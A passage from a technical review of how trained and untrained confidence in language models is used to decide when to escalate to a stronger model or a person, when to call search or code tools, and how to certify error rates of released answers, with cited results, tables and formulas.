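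Listing also rules out majority voting, because each answer appears only once. The choice has to rest on an answer's confidence or its position in the list. Puri and colleagues' comparison supports using lists to find more candidate answers with less compute. It doesn't show that lists are a better way to choose among those answers, because it doesn't include a confidence-weighted vote over separate responses.

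## Passing questions to a stronger model or a person

Voting can't recover a right answer that none of the samples contain. For such questions, a system can ask a helper, either a stronger model or a person. An operator deciding when to abstain only needs to know how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. To decide when to escalate, the operator also needs to know how likely the helper is to be wrong and how much it costs to ask.

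### When asking is worth its cost

Suppose the model is right with probability p₁ and the helper with probability p₂, and that asking has a cost c, measured in wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs a business $10 and a call to the helper costs $0.50, c is 0.05. The expected loss is 1 − p₁ from keeping the model's answer and (1 − p₂) + c from escalating. The system should therefore escalate when

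1 − p₁ > (1 − p₂) + c, or equivalently p₂ − p₁ > c.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule has a lower expected loss. The same rule works for an operator with a fixed budget. If the operator can escalate only 20% of questions, they set c at the level where 20% qualify. A wrong decision increases the expected loss by the difference between the two sides of the inequality, so mistakes do little harm when the two sides are nearly equal.

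The table applies the rule to four hypothetical questions with c = 0.05.

| Question | Model's chance of being right | Helper's chance of being right | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.98 | +0.18 |

The model is equally confident on A and B, but only A is worth escalating, because the helper finds A easy and B hard. A threshold on the model's confidence can't separate them. D is more worth escalating than C, but any threshold that escalates D also escalates C. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the model's confidence could already be exactly right on all four questions.

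Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on the first model's confidence is as good as the optimal rule if p₁ and p₁ − p₂ rank questions in the same order. The rankings match when the helper is equally reliable on every question. If the helper is always 90% reliable and c is 0.05, the system should escalate whenever the model's chance of being right is below 0.85. An operator can set that threshold directly only if the model's confidence is calibrated.

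Jitkrittum and colleagues also identify cases where a confidence threshold goes wrong. A specialist helper may do worse than the first model outside its specialty, and the first model may be least confident on those same questions. Some questions have unreliable reference answers, so both models do badly on them and escalation wastes money. Confidence can also be misleading on unfamiliar material. In such cases, they got better results by training a small additional model to estimate the benefit of escalating.

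The first model's cost also matters, because that model runs on every question. If it costs c₁ per question, the helper costs c₂, and the system escalates a share r of questions, the average cost per question is c₁ + r·c₂. Sending every question to the helper costs c₂ per question, so the two-step system is cheaper only if r < 1 − c₁/c₂. If the first model costs a tenth as much as the helper, the system breaks even when it escalates 90% of questions. Escalated questions also take longer. In the grading system of *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), each escalated decision takes the small model's time plus the large model's.

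### Routing mathematics problems

Wang and colleagues used a confidence threshold to decide which mathematics problems to pass from Qwen3-8B to a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Flash. They trained Qwen3-8B with four methods that reward confidence, each with and without first applying CalibSFT, the fine-tuning step that spreads out a model's confidence values. They used half of 4,828 questions from eight benchmarks to set the threshold and the other half to measure the results, and averaged over ten random splits.

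They looked for the lowest threshold that kept one kind of loss within a tolerance of 1% or 2% of all questions, with a statistical safety margin. This loss occurs when the system keeps the small model's wrong answer to a question the stronger model would have got right. Accuracy can't fall by more than this loss below the 82.58% reached by sending every question to the stronger model. Each cell shows the result without CalibSFT, then with it.

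| Training method | Escalated, 1% tolerance | Tokens saved, 1% tolerance | Escalated, 2% tolerance | Tokens saved, 2% tolerance | Accuracy, 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.0% → 60.3% | 10.1% → 17.9% | 45.9% → 39.2% | 23.3% → 36.1% | 83.33% → 82.47% |
| ReDoubt | 67.4% → 55.3% | 10.1% → 23.8% | 43.1% → 36.3% | 27.1% → 42.1% | 83.24% → 82.60% |
| CoCA | 98.7% → 71.7% | 0.6% → 17.3% | 98.7% → 51.2% | 0.6% → 33.1% | 82.61% → 82.42% |
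| DCPO | 82.9% → 77.4% | 5.6% → 12.2% | 82.9% → 33.3% | 5.6% → 43.5% | 82.64% → 82.80% |

CalibSFT made the largest difference for DCPO at the 2% tolerance, where the escalation rate fell from 82.9% to 33.3% and token savings rose from 5.6% to 43.5%. This gain isn't typical. Without CalibSFT, neither DCPO nor CoCA escalated any less when the tolerance rose from 1% to 2%, probably because many answers had the same confidence. RLCR already had more usable thresholds, and CalibSFT reduced its escalation rate by only 6.7 points.

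The comparison for RLCR isn't at equal accuracy either. The combined system answered 83.33% of questions correctly without CalibSFT and 82.47% with it. The first figure is higher than the stronger model's accuracy alone, because the small model sometimes solves problems that the stronger one gets wrong. Both results are within the tolerance, but some of the reduction in escalation came from allowing lower accuracy.

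Token savings can be much smaller than the share of questions the small model keeps. At the 1% tolerance, RLCR without CalibSFT kept 35.0% of the questions but saved only 10.1% of the stronger model's tokens. The stronger model would have used less than a third of its average tokens per question on the kept questions, because high confidence selects for easy questions, which also take the stronger model fewer tokens. The savings also leave out the compute used to run Qwen3-8B on every question. CoCA without CalibSFT saved so few tokens that running the small model could easily have used more compute than it saved.

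The experiment shows the value of a better start to confidence training. Because all eight versions had trained confidence, there was no untrained version to compare them with, so the experiment can't measure how much the training itself helps.

### Trained against untrained confidence

Li and colleagues made that comparison with ConfTuner, their method for fine-tuning confidence with a squared-error loss. Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, and GPT-4o revised the answers with the lowest confidence. With the same number of revisions, between 100 and 400, accuracy was higher with ConfTuner than with the untuned model, by up to 9.3% on HotpotQA and 5.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

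When the number of revisions is fixed, confidence scores matter only for how they rank the answers. ConfTuner's large improvement in calibration therefore can't explain the gain, and its ranking improved only modestly, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to 0.74 on HotpotQA and from 0.54 to 0.57 on TruthfulQA. The reported gains are the largest across the different numbers of revisions, so the typical gain was smaller. The tuned and untuned models may also have given different answers, which would affect accuracy regardless of how well each model chose which answers to revise.

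The helper's answer may also be wrong, so a system could use a second confidence estimate to decide whether to escalate again. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge GPT-4o's answers. Averaged over five datasets, Llama's confidence in those answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. They didn't test whether these estimates improve decisions about escalating again.

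### When both models find the same questions hard

A model's confidence can be good at predicting its own mistakes and still be a poor guide to escalation, if it is low mainly on questions that defeat the helper as well. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for this effect. It gives the gain in accuracy from escalating the least confident answers rather than the same number at random, averaged over all escalation rates. For two models, the gain is

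a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½),

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the model and the helper. AUROC₁ measures how well the model's confidence predicts whether its own answer is right. AUROC₂ measures how well the same confidence predicts whether the helper's answer is right.

Suppose a model has 60% accuracy, its helper has 80%, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If the model's confidence carries no information about the helper's mistakes, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 percentage points. The gain drops to 4.0 points when AUROC₂ is 0.7 and to 0.8 points when it is 0.9.

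This could limit the benefit of trained confidence, because a model can earn much of the reward from a proper scoring rule just by recognizing hard questions. If those questions are also hard for the helper, training raises both AUROCs and some of the benefit cancels out. So we can't predict how much escalation will improve from an improvement in ordinary AUROC alone.

Bouchard tested systems built from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks, with nine scores for deciding when to escalate. Bouchard ruled out stated confidence as a score because asking for it afterwards takes an extra call. That objection wouldn't apply to RLCR, where the model gives its confidence in the same response as the answer. For every score and benchmark, the best two-model system was on average 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget.

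Comparing two of the scores directly tests whether it helps to consider the next model. Bouchard trained both on the same numerical representations of the question and answer, one to predict whether the current model was right and the other to predict how much the next model would improve on it. The table gives the gain over the best single model, in percentage points. The second column uses the best of five untrained scores on each benchmark, which slightly favors the untrained scores.

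| Benchmark | Best token-probability score | Trained to predict correctness | Trained to predict the benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Predicting the benefit of escalating worked better than predicting correctness on four of the five benchmarks, as the escalation rule implies. But it beat the best simple score by at most 0.7 points, and did worse than that score on two benchmarks. A threshold on the first model's confidence, though incomplete in theory, already achieved most of the available gain with these models.

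Using more than two models helped very little. Allowing three, four or five did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. To test whether better confidence scores would change this, Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9, well above the 0.63 to 0.80 of the real ones. When the simulated scores depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added between 0.4 and 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. When they also reflected difficulty shared with the other models, these gains disappeared, even though the AUROC was the same.

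In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the best AUROC for stated confidence was 0.87, in mathematics, which is close to the simulated level. But the model that achieved this was first trained with CalibSFT, whose confidence targets partly reflect how hard the question is, so it is unclear whether a third model would be worthwhile with this kind of confidence.

### Deferral within longer tasks

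Errors can do more harm when an AI system works through a task in many steps. In *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested deferral in such tasks with a 4-billion-parameter decision model. At each choice between listed options, the small model assigns a probability to every option. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the system passes the choice to a large model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

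On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the system succeeded in 96.3% of tasks when the large model made every choice and in 95.5% when the small model could defer to it. When the small model had to make every choice, success fell to 40.3%. On SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks, the success rate was 84.3% with or without deferral. Wrong choices evidently reduced success much more in ALFWorld's long searches than in SOPBench.

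Using confidence to select which choices to defer worked much better than selecting them at random. On ALFWorld, the small model kept half of the choices, and 92.4% of those matched the large model's, compared with 68.2% for a random half. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it kept 41%, and 84.3% of those matched, compared with 69.8% for a random selection. These figures measure agreement with the large model, which can also be wrong.

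An ALFWorld task cost roughly a third less when the small model made the choices it was confident about than when the large model made every choice. The paper's headline savings of 75% to 91% are larger because they also include savings from turning written procedures into programs, which doesn't depend on confidence.

Thresholds didn't carry over well to new tasks. Li, He and colleagues chose each one so that, in practice runs, the two models would agree on at least 95% of the choices the small model kept. Agreement was lower on the test tasks for ALFWorld and WebShop. They also tried a single threshold, set on other tasks, for all three benchmarks. With it, the small model kept 40% of the choices on SOPBench and agreed with the large model on all of them, but on WebShop it kept 55% and agreed on only 80.0% of those.

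The small model's training also shows that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence on new material. Ordinary cross-entropy training gave an average ECE of 0.146, and adding a Brier loss gave 0.148. Label smoothing, which trains the model toward probabilities slightly below certainty, lowered it to 0.094. Agreement on the choices the small model kept was 97.7% with label smoothing and 93.7% with the Brier loss. Each figure comes from a single training run.

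### What happens when people read the confidence

No published experiment appears to have used trained confidence to send a language model's uncertain answers to people and then measured how many errors remained. The closest evidence comes from studies of how readers respond to expressions of doubt in a model's answers.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B in two stages to write paragraphs that include its confidence in individual claims.

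1. The untrained model wrote many paragraphs on each topic. Another model summarized them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared, and Llama learned to imitate the summaries.
2. In reinforcement learning, an automated reader used Llama's paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer.

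The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, applied here to the reader's forecast rather than to a number the model writes. The paragraph earns a high reward if it leads the reader to a good forecast.

Band and colleagues then had people read the paragraphs and make forecasts on trivia questions. The readers' forecasts were significantly better calibrated than those of people who read paragraphs from models trained for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate. The study is good evidence that models can convey trained confidence to human readers. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the readers had to ignore what they already knew and couldn't consult anyone else. The models trained for accuracy also hadn't learned to express doubt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

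Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, came closer to measuring a decision. They trained Mistral-7B on pairs of responses, teaching it to prefer those that lead a simulated listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This has a similar aim to training with a proper scoring rule, but doesn't use one. Five people then accepted or rejected the model's answers to 100 trivia questions, given before and after training. The table leaves out questions whose answers the participants already knew.

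| Answer and decision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

The model gave 37 right answers both before and after training, so the improvement came from how people responded to the wrong ones. They accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 41% afterwards. If they had passed every rejected answer to an expert, the expert would have received 16 cases before training, 63% of them actually wrong, and 31 cases afterwards, 77% of them wrong. With five participants and one small model, the study can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

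People may not respond much when a system shows its uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. The average rating was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. The experiment didn't use trained confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that calibration measures are often not enough to assess the risk of overreliance, and that researchers also need to study how people behave.

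### The assumption of a perfect expert

Assuming that people are always right makes escalation to them look better than it is. With CARE, the method that rewards a model for ranking answers across questions, the model could answer 42.4% of mathematics questions with an error rate of at most 5%. If a perfect expert answered the other 57.6%, at most 2.1% of all answers would be wrong. If the expert got 20% of those questions wrong, the total could be as high as 13.6%, and most of the errors would be the expert's. That is still about half the 26.9% error rate of the model on its own. A realistic error rate for the expert would have to be measured on the escalated questions, because people may also find them harder than average.

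*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids the assumption by testing deferral on two image datasets, CIFAR10-H and HAM10000, whose images several people had already labelled, so the results include real human mistakes. Because they did so before the test, it can't show how they would perform when working through a queue of difficult cases or after seeing the model's answer and confidence.

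## Deciding when to search or use a tool

After a search engine or code interpreter returns its results, the same model has to read them, revise its answer and state a new confidence, so its judgment matters both before and after the call. Escalation differs because a stronger model or a person supplies the new answer.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| First answer | The mistake lies in the reasoning, which a search won't fix |
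| Confidence | The model is sure of a wrong answer, so the system doesn't call the tool |
| Decision to call | The threshold ignores whether the tool can help with this question |
| Result | The search returns irrelevant text, or the code runs but computes the wrong thing |
| Revised answer | The model overlooks good evidence, or drops a right answer because of bad evidence |
| Revised confidence | Confidence rises because the search found something, even if it doesn't support the answer |

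### What a search is worth

Suppose we treat one search as being as bad as 0.1 wrong answers. If searching raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the net gain is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the model should search. If it raises the chance only from 0.9 to 0.93, the net gain is 0.03 − 0.1 = −0.07, so the model should answer without searching. This is the escalation rule with the helper's accuracy replaced by the model's own accuracy after the search.

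As with escalation, low confidence alone isn't enough reason to search or use a tool. If a fact is hardly documented anywhere, a search might raise the chance of a correct answer only from 0.2 to 0.25.

Let p be the chance that the current answer is right, f the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. Before costs,

gain = (1 − p)f − pb.

Suppose a search corrects a wrong answer with probability f, makes a right answer wrong with probability b, and carries a penalty c, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. If f and b were the same for every question, the system should search whenever p, its confidence in its current answer, is below (f − c)/(f + b). This threshold is 0.75 for f = 0.7, b = 0.1 and c = 0.1. In practice f varies with what the tool can find, which confidence in the current answer does little to predict.

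High confidence is a more reliable guide to whether to search than low confidence. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, point out that a tool can't improve an answer by more than the answer falls short. If a search must raise the chance of a right answer by at least 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, it can't be worthwhile when the current answer is already more than 90% likely to be right.

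### Triggering retrieval with trained confidence

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward, since 2p − p² equals 1 − (1 − p)². Training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.38 to 0.05, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

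They then used the confidence to decide when to retrieve documents, testing this on 500 questions from each of five datasets. The model first answered without documents. If its confidence triggered a search, it retrieved once and answered again. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, overall and for three of the datasets. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, while most questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA require only one.

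| Retrieval | Questions with a search | All five | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 25.9% | 5.6% | 29.2% | 54.8% |
| Always | 100% | 28.4% | 9.8% | 25.4% | 43.0% |
| Untrained confidence | 13.1% | 21.8% | 10.8% | 17.8% | 42.4% |
| Trained confidence | 48.1% | 41.6% | 21.8% | 52.4% | 63.2% |

With trained confidence, the system made fewer than half as many searches as with constant retrieval and was 13 points more accurate. However, the five separate scores for trained confidence average 43.6%, so one of the published figures must be wrong. Always retrieving lowered accuracy on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so searching selectively could improve it. Untrained confidence was a poor trigger for searching because the model gave about 90% of its wrong answers a confidence above 0.5. After training, it gave 3.5% of its wrong answers a confidence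 that high.

Better timing can't explain the whole improvement, though. On MuSiQue, never retrieving got 5.6% of questions right and always retrieving got 9.8%. A perfect choice between those two answers on every question would score at most 15.4%. The trained system scored 21.8%, so it must also have given better answers. Running the trained model with retrieval always on and always off would show how much the trigger contributes, but the comparison includes neither run.

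Guo and colleagues also trained a version that writes a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it is unsure. A right answer received a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer received −2 without it and 0 with it. This version answered 40.9% of questions correctly and searched on 61.4%. Using stated confidence instead gave about the same accuracy with fewer searches.

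Rescaling untrained confidence takes less compute than training it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that fitting a curve to stated confidence cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.62 to 0.03 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. It argues that models would struggle to learn calibrated confidence through end-to-end reinforcement learning because they would memorize facts instead. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn it if the reward scores the confidence directly.

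### How the result changes confidence

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of search and code on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model answered questions without tools, then when prompted to use them, then after reinforcement learning that trained tool use but not confidence. The table shows its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

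| Tool and test | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident, though still close to 90%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since faulty code often produces an error message but a search nearly always returns something, and text that shares words with the question can look like support. The subject may also explain part of the difference, because the model used search only for trivia and code only for mathematics.

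Good evidence can improve a model's overall calibration even when it raises confidence in wrong answers, because it also makes more answers right. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) recorded the answers and untrained confidence of three large models after zero, one, two and three rounds of evidence. The evidence always included passages that supported the right answer. The models' ECE fell from 0.26–0.44 before retrieval to 0.06–0.15 after three rounds, as accuracy rose towards confidence.

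Chhikara also fitted a calibration curve to the answers given before retrieval. The curve cut the ECE on new questions to about 0.02 before retrieval, but after three rounds of retrieval the rescaled confidence was worse calibrated than the raw confidence for all three models. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately after tool use.

The revised confidence may also depend too little on the revised answer. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had search agents state their confidence after each retrieval and again after the final answer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without calibration training, the ECE rose from 0.39 after the last retrieval to 0.52 after the answer.

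Researchers tested what determined the model's final confidence on questions it had got wrong by replacing its internal activations at one position with the average from questions it had got right. This raised the final confidence by up to 0.36 on a scale of 1 to 9 when they made the change where the model stated its earlier confidence, but by at most 0.07 when they made it at the last word of the answer. The model evidently based its final confidence more on the confidence it had stated earlier than on a new judgment of the answer.

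### A reward with a margin

Under RLCR, an answer with a confidence of zero earns a reward of zero whether it is right or wrong. Xuan and colleagues worried that an agent could settle into giving bad answers with no confidence, so they designed a reward that keeps right and wrong answers apart. With q for the stated confidence, it pays

- 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer
- −β₂q² for a wrong answer.

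A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)),

which equals p only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. The reward is therefore a proper scoring rule only in that case. Writing β for their common value, the reward then becomes

(1 + β) × (1[correct] − λ(q − 1[correct])²), with λ = β/(1 + β).

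Apart from a constant factor, this is RLCR with a smaller weight λ on the Brier score. With β = 0.5, λ is 1/3, which Xuan and colleagues tested as a separate method.

They trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia and tested them on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and SimpleQA-Verified. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and test.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
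|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 44.0% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 33.8% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| RLCR with Brier weight 1/3 | 44.3% | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Margin reward | 45.7% | 0.24 | 0.74 |

RLCR produced the best confidence but lowered accuracy by 10 points. Its high AUROC is less impressive than it looks, because it is easy to give the lowest confidence to problems the model made no real attempt to solve. The margin reward halved ECE compared with correctness-only training, without lowering accuracy. It has the same form as RLCR with a weight of 1/3 except for the choice of β₁ and β₂, so its small lead over that version must come from that choice or from chance.

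Neither RLCR nor the margin reward reliably protects accuracy in search agents, though RLCR doesn't always lower it. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same two datasets, accuracy was 36.6% with correctness-only training, 36.8% with RLCR and 33.8% with the margin reward. For Qwen3-4B, the margin reward did better than RLCR, with 35.9% accuracy compared with 32.6%.

Confidence trained with the margin reward may also be too coarse for setting a threshold. For two of the three models that Xuan and colleagues trained, the ECE and the Brier score differ by at most 0.003 on every test. The two measures are equal when a model gives only 0% or 100% confidence, and changing the threshold then has almost no effect on how often the model searches.

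The margin reward helped less on harder math problems. For a model that solved problems by running code, the reward cut ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the harder AIME 2024.

### Confidence over many steps

In a long task, it is often unclear whether a single action was right, but the final outcome is known. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent to state, at every step, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent made six attempts at each household task in the ALFWorld simulation. A Brier reward scored the confidence at each step against the outcome of that attempt.

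Across four versions of the reward, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from the model learning that attempts usually fail, since only about 20% succeeded. Ranking also improved, with AUROC on the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

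An agent deciding whether to check its work needs to know if the current attempt is going wrong. Hathidara therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. The agent had learned to recognize tasks it would probably fail, but not attempts that were going wrong. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the same comparison showed a gain of 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full game.

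### Estimating the gain itself

A confidence threshold can trigger searches without improving a system's answers. In Chhikara's recordings, one more round of evidence corrected a wrong answer 17.7% of the time and made a right one wrong 3.6% of the time. Chhikara simulated a system that searched up to three times while its recalibrated confidence was below 0.7, and withheld its answer if confidence was still too low. The table compares this system with one that searched three times on every HotpotQA question and always answered.

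| Model | Rule | Searches per question | Coverage | Accuracy of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | Confidence threshold | 2.4 | 56% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | Always three | 3 | 100% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Confidence threshold | 1.4 | 89% | 89.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Always three | 3 | 100% | 89.3% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the threshold halved the number of searches but withheld 11% of the answers. For Mistral, it prevented few searches and withheld 44% of the answers, and the rest were no more accurate.

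Wu, Lee and colleagues measured how much search helps by asking seven models to describe 500 people, places and other entities with and without it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Taking the better of the results with and without search for each question would have scored 0.94 and required searching on only 39% of questions. Some of that advantage is luck, because scores vary from run to run and no rule could identify the better result beforehand. Search also made 32% of the descriptions less accurate among the 150 entities that GPT-OSS-120B described accurately on its own.

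They then trained small classifiers on the internal activations of six open models. One type predicted whether the model needed help, which is close to what low confidence indicates. It was generally more accurate than the model's own judgment, and using it to allocate a limited number of tool calls improved average performance for all six models. Another type predicted whether the tool would improve the answer, but its predictions were unreliable. Improvement is harder to predict because it also depends on what the tool will return.

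Ordinary training data doesn't show how much a tool call helps because, as *ToolGate* (2026) points out, a single run shows what happened with the call or without it, never both. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates the value of each possible tool call, along with its confidence in that estimate. Removing the confidence lowered the agent's success rate.

Developers could use a proper scoring rule to train a model to estimate how much a search would help. They would run each question with and without a search. Before searching, the model would state the probability that its current answer is right and the probability that its answer after a search would be right, and each would be scored against the corresponding run. The difference between the two probabilities is the expected gain, which the system can compare with the cost of the call. Low confidence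 in the current answer is only a proxy for this gain.

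## Guarantees on the error rate of released answers

Operators often try several confidence thresholds on labelled questions and keep the one that releases the most answers at an acceptable error rate. That threshold may let through more errors on new questions, because the operator chose it for its results on one sample. To measure how often this happens, Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, split two question sets 100 times into a part for choosing the threshold and a part for testing it. They tolerated 15% errors among released answers. On the test part, errors exceeded 15% in 61% to 72% of the splits, depending on the model and the questions.

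Coverage at risk (C@r) makes a method look even better than it is, because it uses the same answers to choose the threshold and to measure the result. Rodriguez and Rohrbach report that CARE could release 345 of its answers to 1,000 mathematics problems (34.5%) at an error tolerance of 5%, which means at most 17 of them were wrong. Even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand, a true error rate as high as 7.3% would be consistent with this result at 95% confidence. C@r is useful for comparing methods on one test set, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate on new questions.

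### Certifying a threshold

A certified threshold comes with a guarantee about the error rate of answers released for future questions, provided those questions resemble the labelled ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the operator chooses an error limit α and an acceptable probability δ, often 5%, that the guarantee fails.

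1. Run the model on a calibration set, and record the confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right.
2. List K candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
3. For each threshold, count the released answers and the errors among them, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is at most α, use the one that releases the most answers. If none passes, release nothing.

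Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate that would produce the observed number of errors or fewer with probability at least δ. If the true error rate is 5%, the probability of seeing no errors in n released answers is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.051 for 58 answers and 0.048 for 59. With one threshold fixed in advance, an operator therefore needs 59 released answers without an error to certify a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

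| Errors among released answers | Released answers needed to certify 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 4% of them | about 1,350 |

The required number of released answers rises steeply as the observed error rate approaches the limit. Only released answers count, so a system that answers a fifth of its questions needs about 295 calibration questions to get 59. A 1% limit requires 299 released answers without an error.

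Testing more thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, K. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which raises the minimum from 59 error-free answers to 117. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) avoids the division by testing thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure. This procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. But very strict thresholds release few answers, and with a 5% error limit, the procedure stops immediately unless the first threshold releases at least 59.

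Some papers omit the correction for testing many thresholds. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with δ divided by K, but their published algorithm tests every confidence value in the calibration set at the full δ and continues after failures, so the proof doesn't cover it. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, try 100 thresholds without the correction. They set a 10% limit on the error rate and allow a 5% chance of exceeding it, yet the error rate on the test half of a set of science questions exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of random splits. The missing correction and chance variation in the test half are likelier causes than the small calibration set they blame, because a valid bound becomes stricter when data are scarce.

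The choice of bound also affects how many answers are needed. Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate and needs 600 error-free answers where Clopper–Pearson needs 59. Dong and Shinnou tried both on TriviaQA with a 5% limit and 100 random splits. Hoeffding's bound never produced a threshold for six of the seven models, while Clopper–Pearson produced one in every split for four of the seven.

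A 95% guarantee means that at most 5% of calibration sets lead to a wrong certificate. Sets that lead to no certificate count as successes, so more than 5% of the certificates issued can be wrong. For one weak model on a set of common-sense questions, Dong and Shinnou's procedure found a threshold for the 5% error limit in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%.

The basic procedure dates from 2017 and isn't specific to language models. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) use it in *When should we trust the annotation?* to decide which molecules identified from mass spectra to accept automatically and which to set aside, for instance for an expert to review.

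### Two kinds of error limit

The procedure above limits selective risk, the error rate among released answers. Other guarantees limit the share of all questions on which the system releases a wrong answer, or the *joint error rate*. The two are related by

selective risk = joint error rate / coverage.

Suppose the limit is 5% and the system answers 20 of every 100 questions. A limit on the joint error rate allows five wrong answers per 100 questions, so a quarter of the released answers could be wrong. A limit on selective risk allows only one wrong answer among the 20.

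Conformal risk control, a widely used method, limits the joint error rate when researchers apply it to abstention in its standard form. With n calibration questions, it takes the lowest threshold at which

(released errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For 1,000 questions and a 5% limit, this allows 49 released errors, whether the system released 900 answers or 200. The proof relies on the number of released errors never increasing when the threshold is raised. But selective risk can rise with the threshold, because a stricter threshold may remove right answers and leave the wrong ones.

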